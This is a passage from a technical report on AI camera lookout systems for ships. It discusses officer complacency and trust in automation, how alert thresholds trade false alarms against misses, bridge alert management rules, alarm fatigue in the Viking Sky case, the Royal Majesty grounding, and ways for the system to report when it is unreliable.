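| Rate of drift | 3° per minute | 1° per minute |
| Alarm after start of fault | 6 min 54 s | 12 min 30 s |
| Noticed before the alarm | 8 (16%) | 9 (15%) |
| Noticed after the alarm | 7 (14%) | 9 (15%) |
| Did not notice | 35 (70%) | 42 (70%) |
| Fastest reaction | 3 min 33 s | 6 min 39 s |
| Slowest reaction | 9 min 13 s | 16 min 45 s |

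In the first study, even the fastest participant reacted only after the ship was more than 10 degrees off course. Noticing that something was wrong was also much easier than finding out what. In the second study, eight of the 60 participants switched the autopilot to the working gyrocompass, and only three participants completed all the steps the researchers required for a correct diagnosis.

The faults began 9 and 12.5 minutes into the exercises, well before the half-hour limit from the vigilance experiments, so fatigue from a long watch can't explain the results. Paperwork may have distracted the participants, but the second study supports this only weakly, since those who completed the most and those who completed the least all missed the fault.

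Chan also gave the first group a mechanical fault, in which the rudder moved 7.5 degrees to starboard. This time 45 of the 50 reacted, 26 of them before the alarm. Of the 24 who had not yet noticed the rudder fault, 19 reacted once the alarm sounded. With the gyrocompass, only 7 of the remaining 42 reacted after the alarm, although they had nearly as much time. An alarm helped much less when the officer then looked at the main display and found the expected heading.

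Chan expected people to respond better to mechanical faults than to automation faults, and they did. But trust in automation may not have caused the difference, because the rudder fault was also easier to see. The radar showed the ship turning, and the stars moved past the window. The gyrocompass fault removed the most obvious evidence. Neither study gave the same compass fault to people steering by hand, which would have been a fair test of the effect of automation.

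The second study's 30% figure also needs care because it averages two very different groups. Everyone watched a five-minute video just before the exercise. Half of those whose video covered complacency and awareness noticed the fault, compared with a tenth of those whose video covered equipment. The study had no group without a video. Real watches are much longer and officers at sea don't expect a test, so the rate on a ship could well be lower.

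Most participants in these studies, including half of the second and third officers in the first study, did not make the independent checks that would have revealed a hidden fault. Using these results as the officer's miss rate in the risk formula would be a mistake, because a drifting compass is harder to notice than many boats, and a wrong display is a different problem from a boat that is hard to see.

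### What officers say about trusting AI

Even if officers who trust a system check it less, recent studies suggest that a questionnaire would not help an owner identify the problem very well.

Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed maritime professionals and students between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Respondents viewed two simulated collision situations, one simple and one crowded, along with an AI assistant's advice.

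The respondents trusted the assistant cautiously. On a five-point scale, they typically disagreed that it was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about statements expressing confidence in it. Trust was about the same in both situations and did not differ significantly by age or experience. Most respondents said that the advice had not changed what they intended to do, but they had little reason to change their minds, because the assistant was always right and they generally were too. The survey therefore could not show whether they would have noticed bad advice.

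Several respondents worried about over-reliance. One wrote that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and others expected junior officers to lose the ability to judge traffic. These are informed predictions, but the respondents were imagining how others would behave after long use.

Stated trust was also a confusing guide in the Newcastle study by Chan and colleagues. Participants who noticed the compass fault reported less trust in the automated systems they had trained on, but were more likely to say they would trust the ship's automation when tired. The researchers suspect that the wording of the questions caused confusion. On a separate awareness test covering speed, heading and nearby traffic, participants who missed the fault scored slightly, but not significantly, higher than those who noticed it. To find out whether officers check the system, an owner will have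 to observe them at work.

### Is "complacency" an explanation?

An officer cannot look everywhere at once, so it makes sense to spend less time checking a source that is nearly always right. Moray and Inagaki (2000) used this point in *Attention and Complacency* to object to the complacency research. They argued that a person is complacent only if they check less often than the best possible strategy would require. Even someone who follows that strategy will miss some events while attending to something else for good reason, so a missed event alone does not prove complacency.

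Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue in *Human factors and folk models* that the concept of complacency relabels an event without breaking it down into anything measurable. If investigators say that an officer failed to notice a boat because of complacency, and their only evidence of complacency is that the officer failed to notice it, no finding could prove them wrong. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather study what people do than infer their state of mind.

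In the Newcastle study, Chan and colleagues treat the low share of participants who noticed the fault as evidence of complacency. But their cameras and microphones could not show precisely where participants were looking, and they acknowledge that eye-tracking would have helped. Some participants may have checked the heading repeatedly on a display that was wrong. If so, calling them complacent would hide the more useful finding that they checked the wrong instrument.

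A reanalysis of earlier flight-simulation data gives the critics some support. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the losses from different ways of dividing attention. People who used constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time, the opposite of what we would expect if growing trust were making them careless. In this model, the best checking strategy was also the same however reliable the automation was.

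That last result sounds odd, but a simplified ship example shows how it can arise. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which dangerous contacts appear that the system misses, $W$ the window in which the officer can still find them, $H$ the harm if nobody does, and $k$ the cost of a look. If the officer looks every $T$ minutes, with $T$ at least as long as $W$, and every look in the window succeeds, the expected cost per minute is

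$$\lambda H\left(1-\frac{W}{T}\right)+\frac{k}{T} = \lambda H - \frac{\lambda H W - k}{T}$$

If $\lambda H W$ is greater than $k$, shortening the interval $T$ helps until it equals $W$, after which extra looks find nothing new. A better system reduces $\lambda$, but the best interval stays at $W$ until contacts become too rare for looking to be worthwhile. If a look can miss a contact, the result is less clear-cut, because extra looks within the window can be useful and their value depends on how often the system misses something.

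The same example can test whether checking very little would be sensible on a ship. About one look in 1,500 finds a contact that the system has missed. If each look takes ten seconds, an officer needs a little over four hours of looking to find one such contact. With IALA's causation probability and an unaided miss rate of 2%, about one missed contact in 220 would end in a collision, so preventing one collision takes roughly 900 hours of looking. That is a small amount of time to spend avoiding a collision that could kill a fishing crew. Rare checking can be rational in principle, but figures like these do not justify leaving the horizon unwatched for long periods.

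An officer's own experience will suggest that checking adds little. At eight hours of watchkeeping a day, 1,500 looks take 25 days. The officer may look carefully for several weeks without finding anything the system had not already reported, while unfinished paperwork brings complaints the same day. Checking less can then be a reasonable response to what the officer sees and is rewarded for, even though it is the wrong policy for the ship. Telling the officer to be less complacent does not address the cause.

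At other times, looking away is right for the ship too. An officer avoiding a ferry at close range may have no attention to spare for the other side of the ship, and if the system misses a boat there, the officer has not necessarily done anything wrong. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, argue more generally that designers treat variation in human behaviour as a defect, when people's adjustments often make an imperfect design work. An officer who looks more often near fishing grounds than in mid-ocean is making such an adjustment, and requiring the same interval between checks everywhere could make the watch worse.

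People working with a constant routine still caught fewer of its misses in the experiments, whatever we call the reason. But the objections do mean that a count of missed events can't show whether people checked too little or checked sensibly and were unlucky.

### Measuring whether an officer checks too little

To make that distinction, researchers have to record how often the officer looks and compare this with a standard set before the trial. The standard should depend on how long each type of contact is visible, how often the system misses it, and how urgent the officer's other tasks are. An officer who looks every 20 minutes when the standard is every 8 is checking too rarely, even if nothing happens. If an officer meets the standard and still misses a boat, the problem is something other than how often they look.

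Eye-tracking glasses can record the looks, although those in the Danish ferry trials worked only in daylight. At night, a camera that records which way the officer's head is turned would give a rougher measure. The trials without the AI alert system, which an owner needs anyway to measure $h$, should use the same contacts and paperwork, so that the owner can tell whether the system changed the officer's behaviour or the officer always looked that rarely.

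Another test is to compare how often an officer looks out in clear weather and in fog. Boats become visible later in fog, which leaves less time to act, so an officer who is sampling sensibly will look more often. An officer who looks equally often in both is probably responding more to the lack of alerts than to the danger outside.

If an officer looks at the right patch of sea but fails to notice a boat, researchers can show the officer recorded scenes, half of which contain a dangerous contact. If the officer misses or misjudges many of these contacts even with full attention, the cause is probably that the officer lacks skill or the boats are too hard to see. Comparing the officer with others who have never used the system can help separate these causes. If the officer finds nearly all the contacts, researchers can repeat the test with contacts in only one scene in a hundred. A sharp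 rise in misses would suggest that the officer misses contacts because they are rare.

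## Choosing which alerts sound, how loudly and for whom

Officers may stop believing an AI alert system that sounds too often, but if it rarely sounds, they have to find more boats unaided. The manufacturer or owner has to decide what confidence level triggers an alert, what form the alert takes, and who receives it.

### Setting the threshold

Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.35 would trigger an alert for the fishing boat that scored 0.4 in the earlier example, but also for every wave crest and glint of sun that scores between 0.35 and 0.5. Only better software or sensors can reduce both misses and false alarms.

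Suppose a ship meets 2,000 contacts in a month, 4 of them dangerous. If $p$ is the share of contacts that are dangerous, $d$ the share of those that the system detects, and $f$ the share of harmless contacts that set off an alert, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

Two possible settings give very different results.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
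| Dangerous contacts detected | 95% | 85% |
| Harmless contacts that set off an alert | 2% | 0.2% |
| Real alerts per month | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| False alarms per month | 40 | 4 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 9% | 46% |
| Dangerous contacts missed per month | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A false alarm rate of 2% across 1,996 harmless contacts produces about 40 false alarms. The system would need a false alarm rate of about 0.19% for half of its alerts to be real while still detecting 95% of the dangerous contacts.

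The sensitive setting produces about 90 extra false alarms for each extra dangerous contact it detects. If each takes ten seconds to check, that adds 15 minutes of work. In the previous section's example, officers needed over four hours of unprompted looking to find one contact that the system had missed, even though dangerous contacts were much more common there. Judged by time alone, checking the extra alarms is the more efficient way to find dangerous contacts.

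The more serious problem with false alarms is that officers may start to dismiss alerts. Suppose that, under either setting, officers miss 20% of the dangerous contacts that get no alert and 0.1% of those that do. They then miss about 1.1% of all dangerous contacts under the sensitive setting and 3.1% under the strict one. But the strict setting becomes safer if the sensitive setting's extra false alarms lead officers to miss more than about 2.2% of the contacts that get an alert. It also becomes safer if officers search harder because they know it misses more boats, and so miss fewer than about 7% of the contacts that get no alert. The choice of setting therefore depends on how officers respond to false alarms and to missed contacts.

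### What false alarms and misses do to the operator

Researchers distinguish between compliance, which means responding when the system alerts, and reliance, which means attending to other things when it is silent. We might expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance.

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) had participants fly a simulated drone while searching for targets and watching for system failures with an imperfect alerting aid. False alarms were associated with poorer handling of the system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. The second result is what we would expect if participants were watching the gauges themselves.

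The two effects turned out to be less separate than they seemed. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) gave 32 students a tracking task and a monitoring task. False alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did, and they reduced both compliance and reliance. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance.

False alarms did less harm in other studies. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated with a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots watched for conflicting air traffic while doing a tracking task. More false alerts made the pilots less compliant with the alerts, but their tracking improved, and the researchers concluded that systems prone to misses were more harmful. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009)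 examined records from working air traffic controllers, in which about 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that controllers ignored real ones or responded to them late. Controllers had often acted before the alert came.

The controllers were already following the traffic, so they could probably tell quickly whether an alert was real. In clear weather, an officer can do much the same by looking out of the window. In fog, when misses are also most likely, the officer can't check an alert by eye, so false alarms may do more harm.

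The experiments also packed many errors into a short time. At sea, the sensitive setting would miss a dangerous contact about once in five months and the strict setting about once in seven weeks, and the officer might not learn of either miss. Officers would notice much sooner that the sensitive setting gave 40 false alarms a month and the strict setting 4. Misses in the laboratory may have made people search harder, but the strict setting's misses at sea would probably be too rare and too hard to notice to have that effect. This favours the sensitive setting, provided that officers can check its alerts quickly.

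### Grading alerts by likelihood

A system can also use several thresholds at once and show the officer which ones a contact has passed. Suppose the system adds a third, very strict threshold, which 60% of dangerous contacts and 0.01% of harmless ones pass. The month's alerts then divide as follows.

| Grade | Real | False | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 2.4 | 0.2 | 92% |
| Probable | 1.0 | 3.8 | 21% |
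| Possible | 0.4 | 35.9 | 1% |

The total is the same as under the sensitive setting, but most of the false alarms are in a grade that the system can show silently on the screen. Only about seven alerts a month need to sound, and nearly half of them are real. The grade names are a little misleading, since about one "certain" alert in 13 is false and most "probable" ones are false. An owner could instead print the measured share of real alerts beside each grade.

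Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested graded alerts in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, using either colours or synthetic speech. They found that the displays could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their load. But Wickens and Colcombe compared alerts with two and three levels and found no benefit from the third level. The evidence for separating alerts that sound from those that don't is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of grades.

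Officers will soon learn that contacts in the lowest grade, "possible", are almost never real, yet small, unlit boats are likely to be put in that grade because the software has little data on them. Whether an alert sounds should therefore not depend on the grade alone. A doubtful contact half a mile ahead may need a sound, while a confidently identified ferry may not if it will pass three miles away.

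### The international scheme for bridge alerts

Bridge alert management is the international scheme for ranking, presenting, acknowledging and escalating alerts on a ship's bridge. IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) recommends that governments ensure central alert systems installed on or after 1 July 2014 meet the standards. The standards apply to all alerts on the bridge, and a manufacturer who adds an alert that IMO does not require should assign it one of the four priorities used for required alerts.

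| Priority | When it applies | How the bridge presents it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to life or to the ship, requiring immediate action | As a separate IMO code specifies |
| Alarm | A condition that needs immediate attention and action | Continuing sound and flashing message until someone acknowledges it, then a steady message |
| Warning | A condition that is not immediately hazardous but may become so | Brief sound and flashing message, then a steady message after acknowledgement |
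| Caution | A condition that needs more than ordinary attention | Steady message, with no acknowledgement needed |

The officer can silence every alert sound on the bridge with one action, but has to acknowledge alarms and warnings one by one. If nobody acknowledges a silenced alarm within 30 seconds, the sound normally starts again. The UK's approval requirements in *Bridge alert management* include a test of this, and repeated silencing should not stop the sound from returning.

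If nobody acknowledges a warning, the system should repeat it or raise it to an alarm within five minutes. An unacknowledged alarm keeps sounding until someone responds or the condition ends.

IMO also divides alerts into three categories by where the crew can deal with them. Category A alerts, which include danger of collision, need information available only at a particular workstation, so they should sound only there. The officer can handle a category B alert at the central alert panel. Nobody can acknowledge a category C alert from the bridge, because someone elsewhere, such as an engineer, has to deal with it.

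The scheme has two gaps when an AI lookout raises the alerts. Its four priorities rank how urgent a situation is, but they don't show whether the danger is "possible", "probable" or "certain" to be real. The scheme also escalates an alert only if the officer hasn't acknowledged it, and pressing the button stops the message flashing even if nobody has looked for the boat. A manufacturer could close the second gap by making the system raise the alert again if the boat gets closer and neither vessel has changed course.

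### What the MASS Code adds

Chapter 13.3 of the MASS Code extends bridge alert management to ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions. An AI lookout that only advises probably falls outside the Code, but its owner can still use the principles.

If practicable, there should be no more than one alert for each situation that requires attention. This is difficult because different pieces of equipment often react to the same cause. The Nautical Institute's *Clearing the confusion* gives the example of satellite signal jamming, which sets off an alarm on every device that takes its position or time from the satellites. For an AI lookout, the most common duplicate will be a radar alarm for the same boat. The merged alert should still show that the camera and radar agree, since their agreement makes the alert more believable.

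Each alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do. "Object detected" is not enough, but a bearing, a distance and the time to the closest point of approach would be.

The system should also be able to keep the number of alerts low, especially high-priority ones. A manufacturer worried about liability has a reason to label everything an alarm, and an owner may have to resist this labelling when approving the settings.

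Under IMO's rules, only the responsible station handles an alert. IMO also expects the sound to lead the operator to that station, and other relevant stations to show what the operator has done there. The master should have access to the alert system at all times, but the Code leaves open how alerts reach the master. If alerts sounded in the cabin forty-four times a month, many of them at night, the master would lose a lot of sleep, and fewer than four of the alerts would be for real dangers. A sensible arrangement would display every alert in the cabin but sound only the alarms that nobody on the bridge has answered. The bridge watch alarm, which checks whether the officer is awake, already calls for help in a similar way.

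When an operator ashore supervises several ships at once, the station should sort alerts by ship and let the operator pass the alerts for selected ships to another station. Any abnormal situation that involves more than one of the ships should count as an alarm.

### One alert, step by step

The wooden fishing boat from the first section shows how these rules work together. The system gives its alert 12 minutes before the collision, when the boat is 2.9 miles away and about 34 degrees off the starboard bow.

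1. Before presenting the alert, the system checks whether the radar has already raised one for the same boat. If so, it adds the camera's evidence to the existing alert.
2. The system assigns the priority. With 12 minutes left, the situation is not yet immediately hazardous, so the alert is a warning.
3. Because the danger is a collision, the alert belongs to category A. It sounds briefly at the navigating station, and the message there flashes: small vessel, 34 degrees to starboard, 2.9 miles, collision course, 12 minutes.
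4. The officer looks along that bearing, finds the boat and acknowledges the warning. The message stays on, without flashing, until the boat is no longer a danger.
5. If nobody acknowledges it, the system raises the warning to an alarm, which keeps sounding.
6. If the alarm also goes unanswered, it sounds in the master's cabin.

The five-minute limit on escalation is too long here. The ship needs four minutes to turn clear, which leaves the officer eight minutes to respond, and waiting five minutes to escalate an unanswered warning would use more than half of that time. Escalating after two minutes would leave six minutes for a response.

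The system should set an alert's priority by the time remaining, so a late detection should start as an alarm. If the software first detects the boat at 1.5 miles, just over six minutes remain. A warning that escalated to an alarm after five minutes would leave just over one minute, but the ship needs four.

A low boat in a swell disappears behind the waves, so the software may repeatedly detect it for a few seconds and then lose it. If the alert clears each time, the officer sees a message that comes and goes, as it would for glints of sun. The system should treat repeated detections in the same place as one continuing alert.

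### How many alarms ships already have

An AI lookout adds alerts to a bridge that may already be noisy. The classification society Lloyd's Register sent observers to record alarms by hand on two sister passenger ships, and *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024) reports the results. Both ships were less than three years old and compliant with bridge alert management.

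| Passage | Duration | Bridge alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minorca to Mallorca, first ship | 15 h 49 min | 352 |
| La Palma to Tenerife, second ship | 15 h 42 min | 105 |
| Strait of Gibraltar at night, first ship | 2 h 41 min | 163 |

Alarms were most frequent near ports and in busy waters, where officers most need to concentrate. In the Strait of Gibraltar the rate peaked at 74 an hour. The officers kept looking out of the windows while a lookout went round muting the alarms, and they later guessed there had been 50 to 70. They were probably right to ignore the alarms, but they could easily have ignored an AI alert along with the rest.

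The second ship had less than a third as many alarms as the first on a passage of similar length. Its captain had chosen looser settings for the radar and electronic chart than company policy specified, which may explain part of the difference. The ports and the traffic also differed, so the comparison can't show how much the settings mattered.

None of the officers interviewed, including 30 from the bridge, distinguished between alarms and warnings, even after the researchers pointed out the terms. This is a problem for any scheme that ranks alerts by priority. Officers on several ships also routinely ignored the chart alert for crossing into a marked area, and a chief mate told the researchers that it had no value.

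The same officers were fairly positive about the alarms in a questionnaire. Of the 65 who took part, 62% said that most alarms were useful and another 22% called them all essential. Schliemann-Haug acknowledges that some may have been reluctant to criticise their employer's equipment. The study included no container ships, bulk carriers or crude oil tankers, and cruise ships carry far more monitored equipment than most cargo ships, so the study's figures may overstate the alarm load on other ships.

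A loud alarm can itself be a hazard. A cruise ship captain told the researchers that chart alarms sounded at more than 85 decibels on a bridge with a background level of 55 to 60. As the captain read the rules, the limit there was 70. The alarms came from 12 displays, slightly out of sync, and the helmsman couldn't always hear steering orders. An owner should therefore measure a new alert's volume on the ship's own bridge, with the other equipment running.

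Alarms can be a worse problem in engine rooms. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) draws on records from 11 ships. One large cruise ship averaged 105 alarms an hour, though its engineers estimated 22. Under a process-industry standard, 12 an hour is the most one operator can probably handle. On ships designed to leave the engine room unattended at night, alarms interrupted about 63% of rest periods.

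Even on its sensitive setting, the AI lookout would add only one or two false alarms a day, a tiny share of the alerts on a bridge like the first ship's. The officer's difficulty would be noticing and believing the new alert after a day of dismissing others. Speakers at a 2025 webinar held by the maritime publisher Riviera with Orca AI, which makes an AI lookout, discussed such technology as a way to reduce alarm fatigue. It can do that only if the crew can turn off weaker alerts in exchange, because otherwise it adds to the alerts they hear.

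A few alarms usually cause much of the load. In the 11-ship data, the ten most frequent alarms made up nearly 39% of the total on average. On one cruise ship, engineers worked with the crew on the ten most frequent alarms and cut the load by 21% in the first week, and later work removed a further 27%. Many of the alarms were caused by badly tuned equipment or faulty sensors, which the engineers could fix without the manufacturer. An owner could do this work before installing an AI alert system, so that the bridge is already quieter when the new alerts are introduced.

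### The alarms before the Viking Sky blackout

On 23 March 2019, the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost all power in a storm off the Norwegian coast with 1,374 people on board. It drifted to within about a ship's length of running aground before the engineers restored propulsion. According to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024), the three working generators had too little lubricating oil. As the ship pitched and rolled, air reached the pipes that drew oil from the tanks, the oil pressure fell and the generators shut down.

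The alarm system had detected the problem. One alarm from the oil tanks sounded the night before and four more that morning. The engineers acknowledged them, but nobody mentioned them at the change of watch and nobody added oil. About 50 alarms in the early morning watch and 150 in the next were not unusual. NewsInEnglish.no (2019), reporting on the preliminary findings, adds that the low oil volume alarms cleared within seconds after the crew accepted them. Alarms that clear this quickly are easy to dismiss as sensor faults.

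The engineers had some reason to make that mistake. The remote gauges were unreliable, and on the day of the accident they showed less oil in all three tanks than hand measurements did. The crew had responded to the unreliable gauges by lowering the alarm settings. One generator's low-level alarm went from 4.5 cubic metres to 3.0 between February and July 2017. By the day of the accident it must have been lower still, because the gauge read 2.3 with no alarm showing. Any engineer could change a setting, and the system kept no record of who had changed it or why.

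In effect, the crew had moved from a sensitive setting to a strict one without anyone weighing the misses against the false alarms. The same could happen to an AI lookout if tired officers can raise its threshold. Officers need some control because the right setting differs between a crowded strait and the open ocean. The owner could let them choose from a few tested settings, with each change logged and the current setting displayed at every change of watch. After the accident, *Viking Sky*'s managers began logging changes to alarm settings and requiring approval for each one.

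Once the power failed, about 1,000 alarms went off within ten seconds, and the system didn't separate the critical ones from the rest. The crew took 14 minutes to begin adding oil and 39 minutes to restore enough power to move slowly ahead. The number of alarms explains only part of the delay, because the displays had shown low oil pressure since the first generator shut down, 13 minutes before the blackout, and the crew had never practised recovering from a blackout without a standby generator.

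Bridge alert management does not cover engine room alarm systems, and no equivalent standard exists for them. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority recommended that Norway propose one to IMO. Its report also describes the 2010 explosion on the *Queen Mary 2*. During the watch before the explosion, the engineer on duty accepted about one alarm a minute, including a series that indicated trouble in the propulsion system 36 minutes before the explosion. Until a standard exists, owners of AI systems that monitor machinery will have to set their own priorities and escalation rules.

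### Do explanations help officers judge an alert?

Under bridge alert management, an explanation of each alert should be available on request. An AI lookout could show the part of the image that set off the alert, the sensors that detected the contact, the software's score or the track the software predicted.

Most of the maritime work is about systems that plan manoeuvres. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships and proposes a display that adjusts its explanations to the operator's state, to avoid overloading a busy person. *Supporting Human Supervision in Autonomous Collision Avoidance Through Agent Transparency* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) found that navigators understood a situation better when a collision avoidance system showed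 more of its reasoning. Understanding what a system plans to do is useful, but recognising a false alarm is a different skill.

Research outside shipping gives a reason for caution about relying on explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), which used mazes, explanations helped people reject wrong answers when the explanations made checking the AI much easier than solving the maze unaided.

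If that holds on a bridge, the most useful explanation is the one an officer can check fastest. An officer can check a bearing by looking out of the window or at the radar, but has no way to tell whether a score of 0.7 should have been 0.4. A cropped camera image can be checked only in part. It may reveal an obvious glint of sun, but a wave that the software classifies as a boat may also look like one to an officer who sees only the same few pixels. The MASS Code already separates the means of confirming a fire from the means of detecting it. By the same principle, an officer would check for a boat by eye or radar before dismissing the alert.

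A trial could settle much of this by showing officers the same mix of real and false alerts with either a bearing alone, an image or a fuller explanation. It should count both the real alerts they dismiss and the false ones they accept. Even if explanations help officers judge alerts, they can't help when the system misses a hazard and gives no alert.

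## Making the system report when it cannot be relied on

An AI alert system cannot report a boat it has failed to detect, but it can sometimes warn that a miss has become more likely. This gives the officer of the watch a reason to search by eye. The system can base the warning on the condition of its sensors, disagreement between them, the surroundings or the software's own confidence. Each method provides a warning for only some misses.

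### Checking that the sensors work

The simplest check is whether data are still arriving. Each camera frame carries a timestamp, so the software can detect when frames stop arriving or the same frame keeps repeating. It can also measure how sharply the camera shows a fixed object, such as the ship's foremast. A blurred mast suggests salt or water on the lens. A radar that returns no echoes from nearby waves in a rough sea may have lost sensitivity.

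These checks detect breakdowns and gradual deterioration, but they cannot flag a case like the fishing boat that scores 0.4 on a clear morning, because every component is working. A sharp picture of a mast 50 metres away is also weak evidence that the camera can make out a small boat at 3 miles.

The result of a check also has to reach the people and equipment that depend on the sensor. In 1995 a receiver on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* detected its own loss of signal, and the ship still ran aground more than a day later.

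### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

*Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening, in good visibility, it grounded on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading, speed and last known position. The autopilot therefore stopped correcting for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west.

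The receiver signaled the change with chirps lasting one second in total. It then showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a screen about 3 inches high, in the chart room behind the main console. The installer had not connected the receiver to a loud external alarm, although one was available. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them.

The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The autopilot's designers expected a receiver without satellite signals to send blank positions or stop sending. The main console kept showing the ship on its planned track, with no sign that the source of the position had changed. The NTSB says the error lasted more than 34 hours, although its own times for the first loss of signal and the grounding are about 33 and a half hours apart.

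As a cross-check, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver also switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same gyrocompass and speed log, so the two positions matched while the ship drifted. The officers had come to rely on this alarm because it usually sounded when GPS reception was poor.

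Several checks that did not depend on GPS were available.

| Check | What it could have revealed | Why it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, a radio navigation system using stations on land | The ship's true position | The officers treated it as a backup in case GPS failed |
| Depth alarm | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | It was still on the zero setting used in port, instead of the usual 3 metres |
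| Radar | Nantucket Island, on the 12-mile range | The second officer used one radar, on the 6-mile range |
| Buoys marking the route | A missing buoy | The second officer told the master that it had come into view |
| Lookouts | Red lights on the island, then discoloured water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing |

The chief officer had looked for an earlier buoy and found a radar echo at about the expected time and place. The echo probably came from a different buoy, about 17 miles west of the route. The chief officer also testified that two comparisons of GPS with Loran-C that afternoon showed them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because if the drift was steady, the ship was already about 14 miles off course. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

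The master required the officers to plot the ship's position on the chart every hour as a check, but they took these positions from the same GPS receiver, so the plotting could only reproduce the error.

### Comparing sensors that fail for different reasons

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise industry, calls the loss of GPS a "silent" failure at a single point. The NTSB wanted bridge systems to take positions from several independent receivers, compare them, and alert the crew to invalid data or large differences.

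By a rough calculation, such a comparison might have raised an alarm more than a day before the grounding. GPS and Loran-C normally agreed to within a mile near Bermuda, so an alarm set at a 2-mile difference should rarely have sounded without cause. The ship drifted 17 miles in 33 and a half hours, or about half a mile an hour, so with steady drift the alarm would have sounded after about four hours. The NTSB says only that the autopilot could have detected the difference as the ship approached Nantucket, where Loran-C was more accurate.

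An AI lookout can make the same kind of comparison. If the radar tracks a contact where the camera software finds nothing, the system can alert the officer to the contact, or at least mark the place and show that only the radar has detected something there. This catches objects that one sensor misses and another detects.

Sensors used to check each other must not share the same weakness. Two cameras behind the same salt-covered window are a poor check on each other. A daylight camera and a thermal camera may also fail together if one classifier interprets both pictures and cannot recognise a certain kind of boat. Under the MASS Code, measures to reduce risk should account for foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once. The Code also says that the means of confirming a fire should be independent of the means of detecting it, which follows the same reasoning.

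AIS is a useful second source because it works in darkness and fog, but it shows only vessels that transmit. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) describes how AIS signals interfere with each other in congested ports and narrow straits, causing data loss. AIS therefore becomes less reliable as traffic and risk increase. *DAS-AIS Association Patterns for Vessel Monitoring on an Operational Subsea Fibre Link* (2026) compared AIS with signals from an undersea fibre-optic cable over a week in which vessels crossed the cable 460 times. AIS gave useful context for most crossings, but its quality varied between vessels, and the study recommends treating it as supporting evidence rather than exact truth. An AI lookout should therefore not dismiss a camera contact because AIS shows nothing there.

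Comparisons can also reveal a general decline in performance. Suppose the camera software normally finds 95% of the vessels that the radar tracks within 3 miles, but has found only 14 of the last 20. If nothing had changed, a result that bad would occur by chance about once in 3,000 groups of 20. The system can then report that the camera is performing poorly, even if no health check has found a fault. Twenty vessels may pass in an hour or two on a busy coast, but may take days in mid-ocean, and the weather will have changed by then.

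None of this helps if every sensor fails to detect the boat. The wooden fishing boat has no AIS and reflects radar weakly, so if the camera software also misses it, the sensor readings all match and show nothing there. A high score on vessels that radar can track is weak evidence of performance on boats that radar misses.

### Detecting conditions outside the design domain

Fog affects the camera even when no component has failed and no other vessel is near enough for a comparison. A manufacturer can deal with this by specifying the system's operational design domain, such as visibility above 2 miles and waves below 3 metres, and measuring whether the ship is still within it.

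Under the Code, an autonomous or remotely operated system should detect whether it is operating within its design domain. If the system is critical to the ship's operation, an alert should sound when it "exceeds or is about to exceed" that domain. IMO gives no figure in these provisions for how reliable the detection must be. An AI lookout that only advises probably falls outside the Code, but the owner can ask the manufacturer to include both the detection and the alert.

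A warning that the system is "about to exceed" its limits can give the officer time to prepare. If visibility has fallen from 5 miles to 3 in 20 minutes and the system's limit is 2, it can warn the officer about ten minutes before visibility reaches that limit. That may be enough time to call an extra lookout.

When one system leaves its domain, the ship can sometimes continue without stopping or entering a fallback state. IMO treats this as a "degraded state" as long as the ship as a whole can stay within its operating limits. A ship whose camera is useless in fog may be able to continue at a lower speed with radar and a human lookout, but only if the crew know that the camera is useless.

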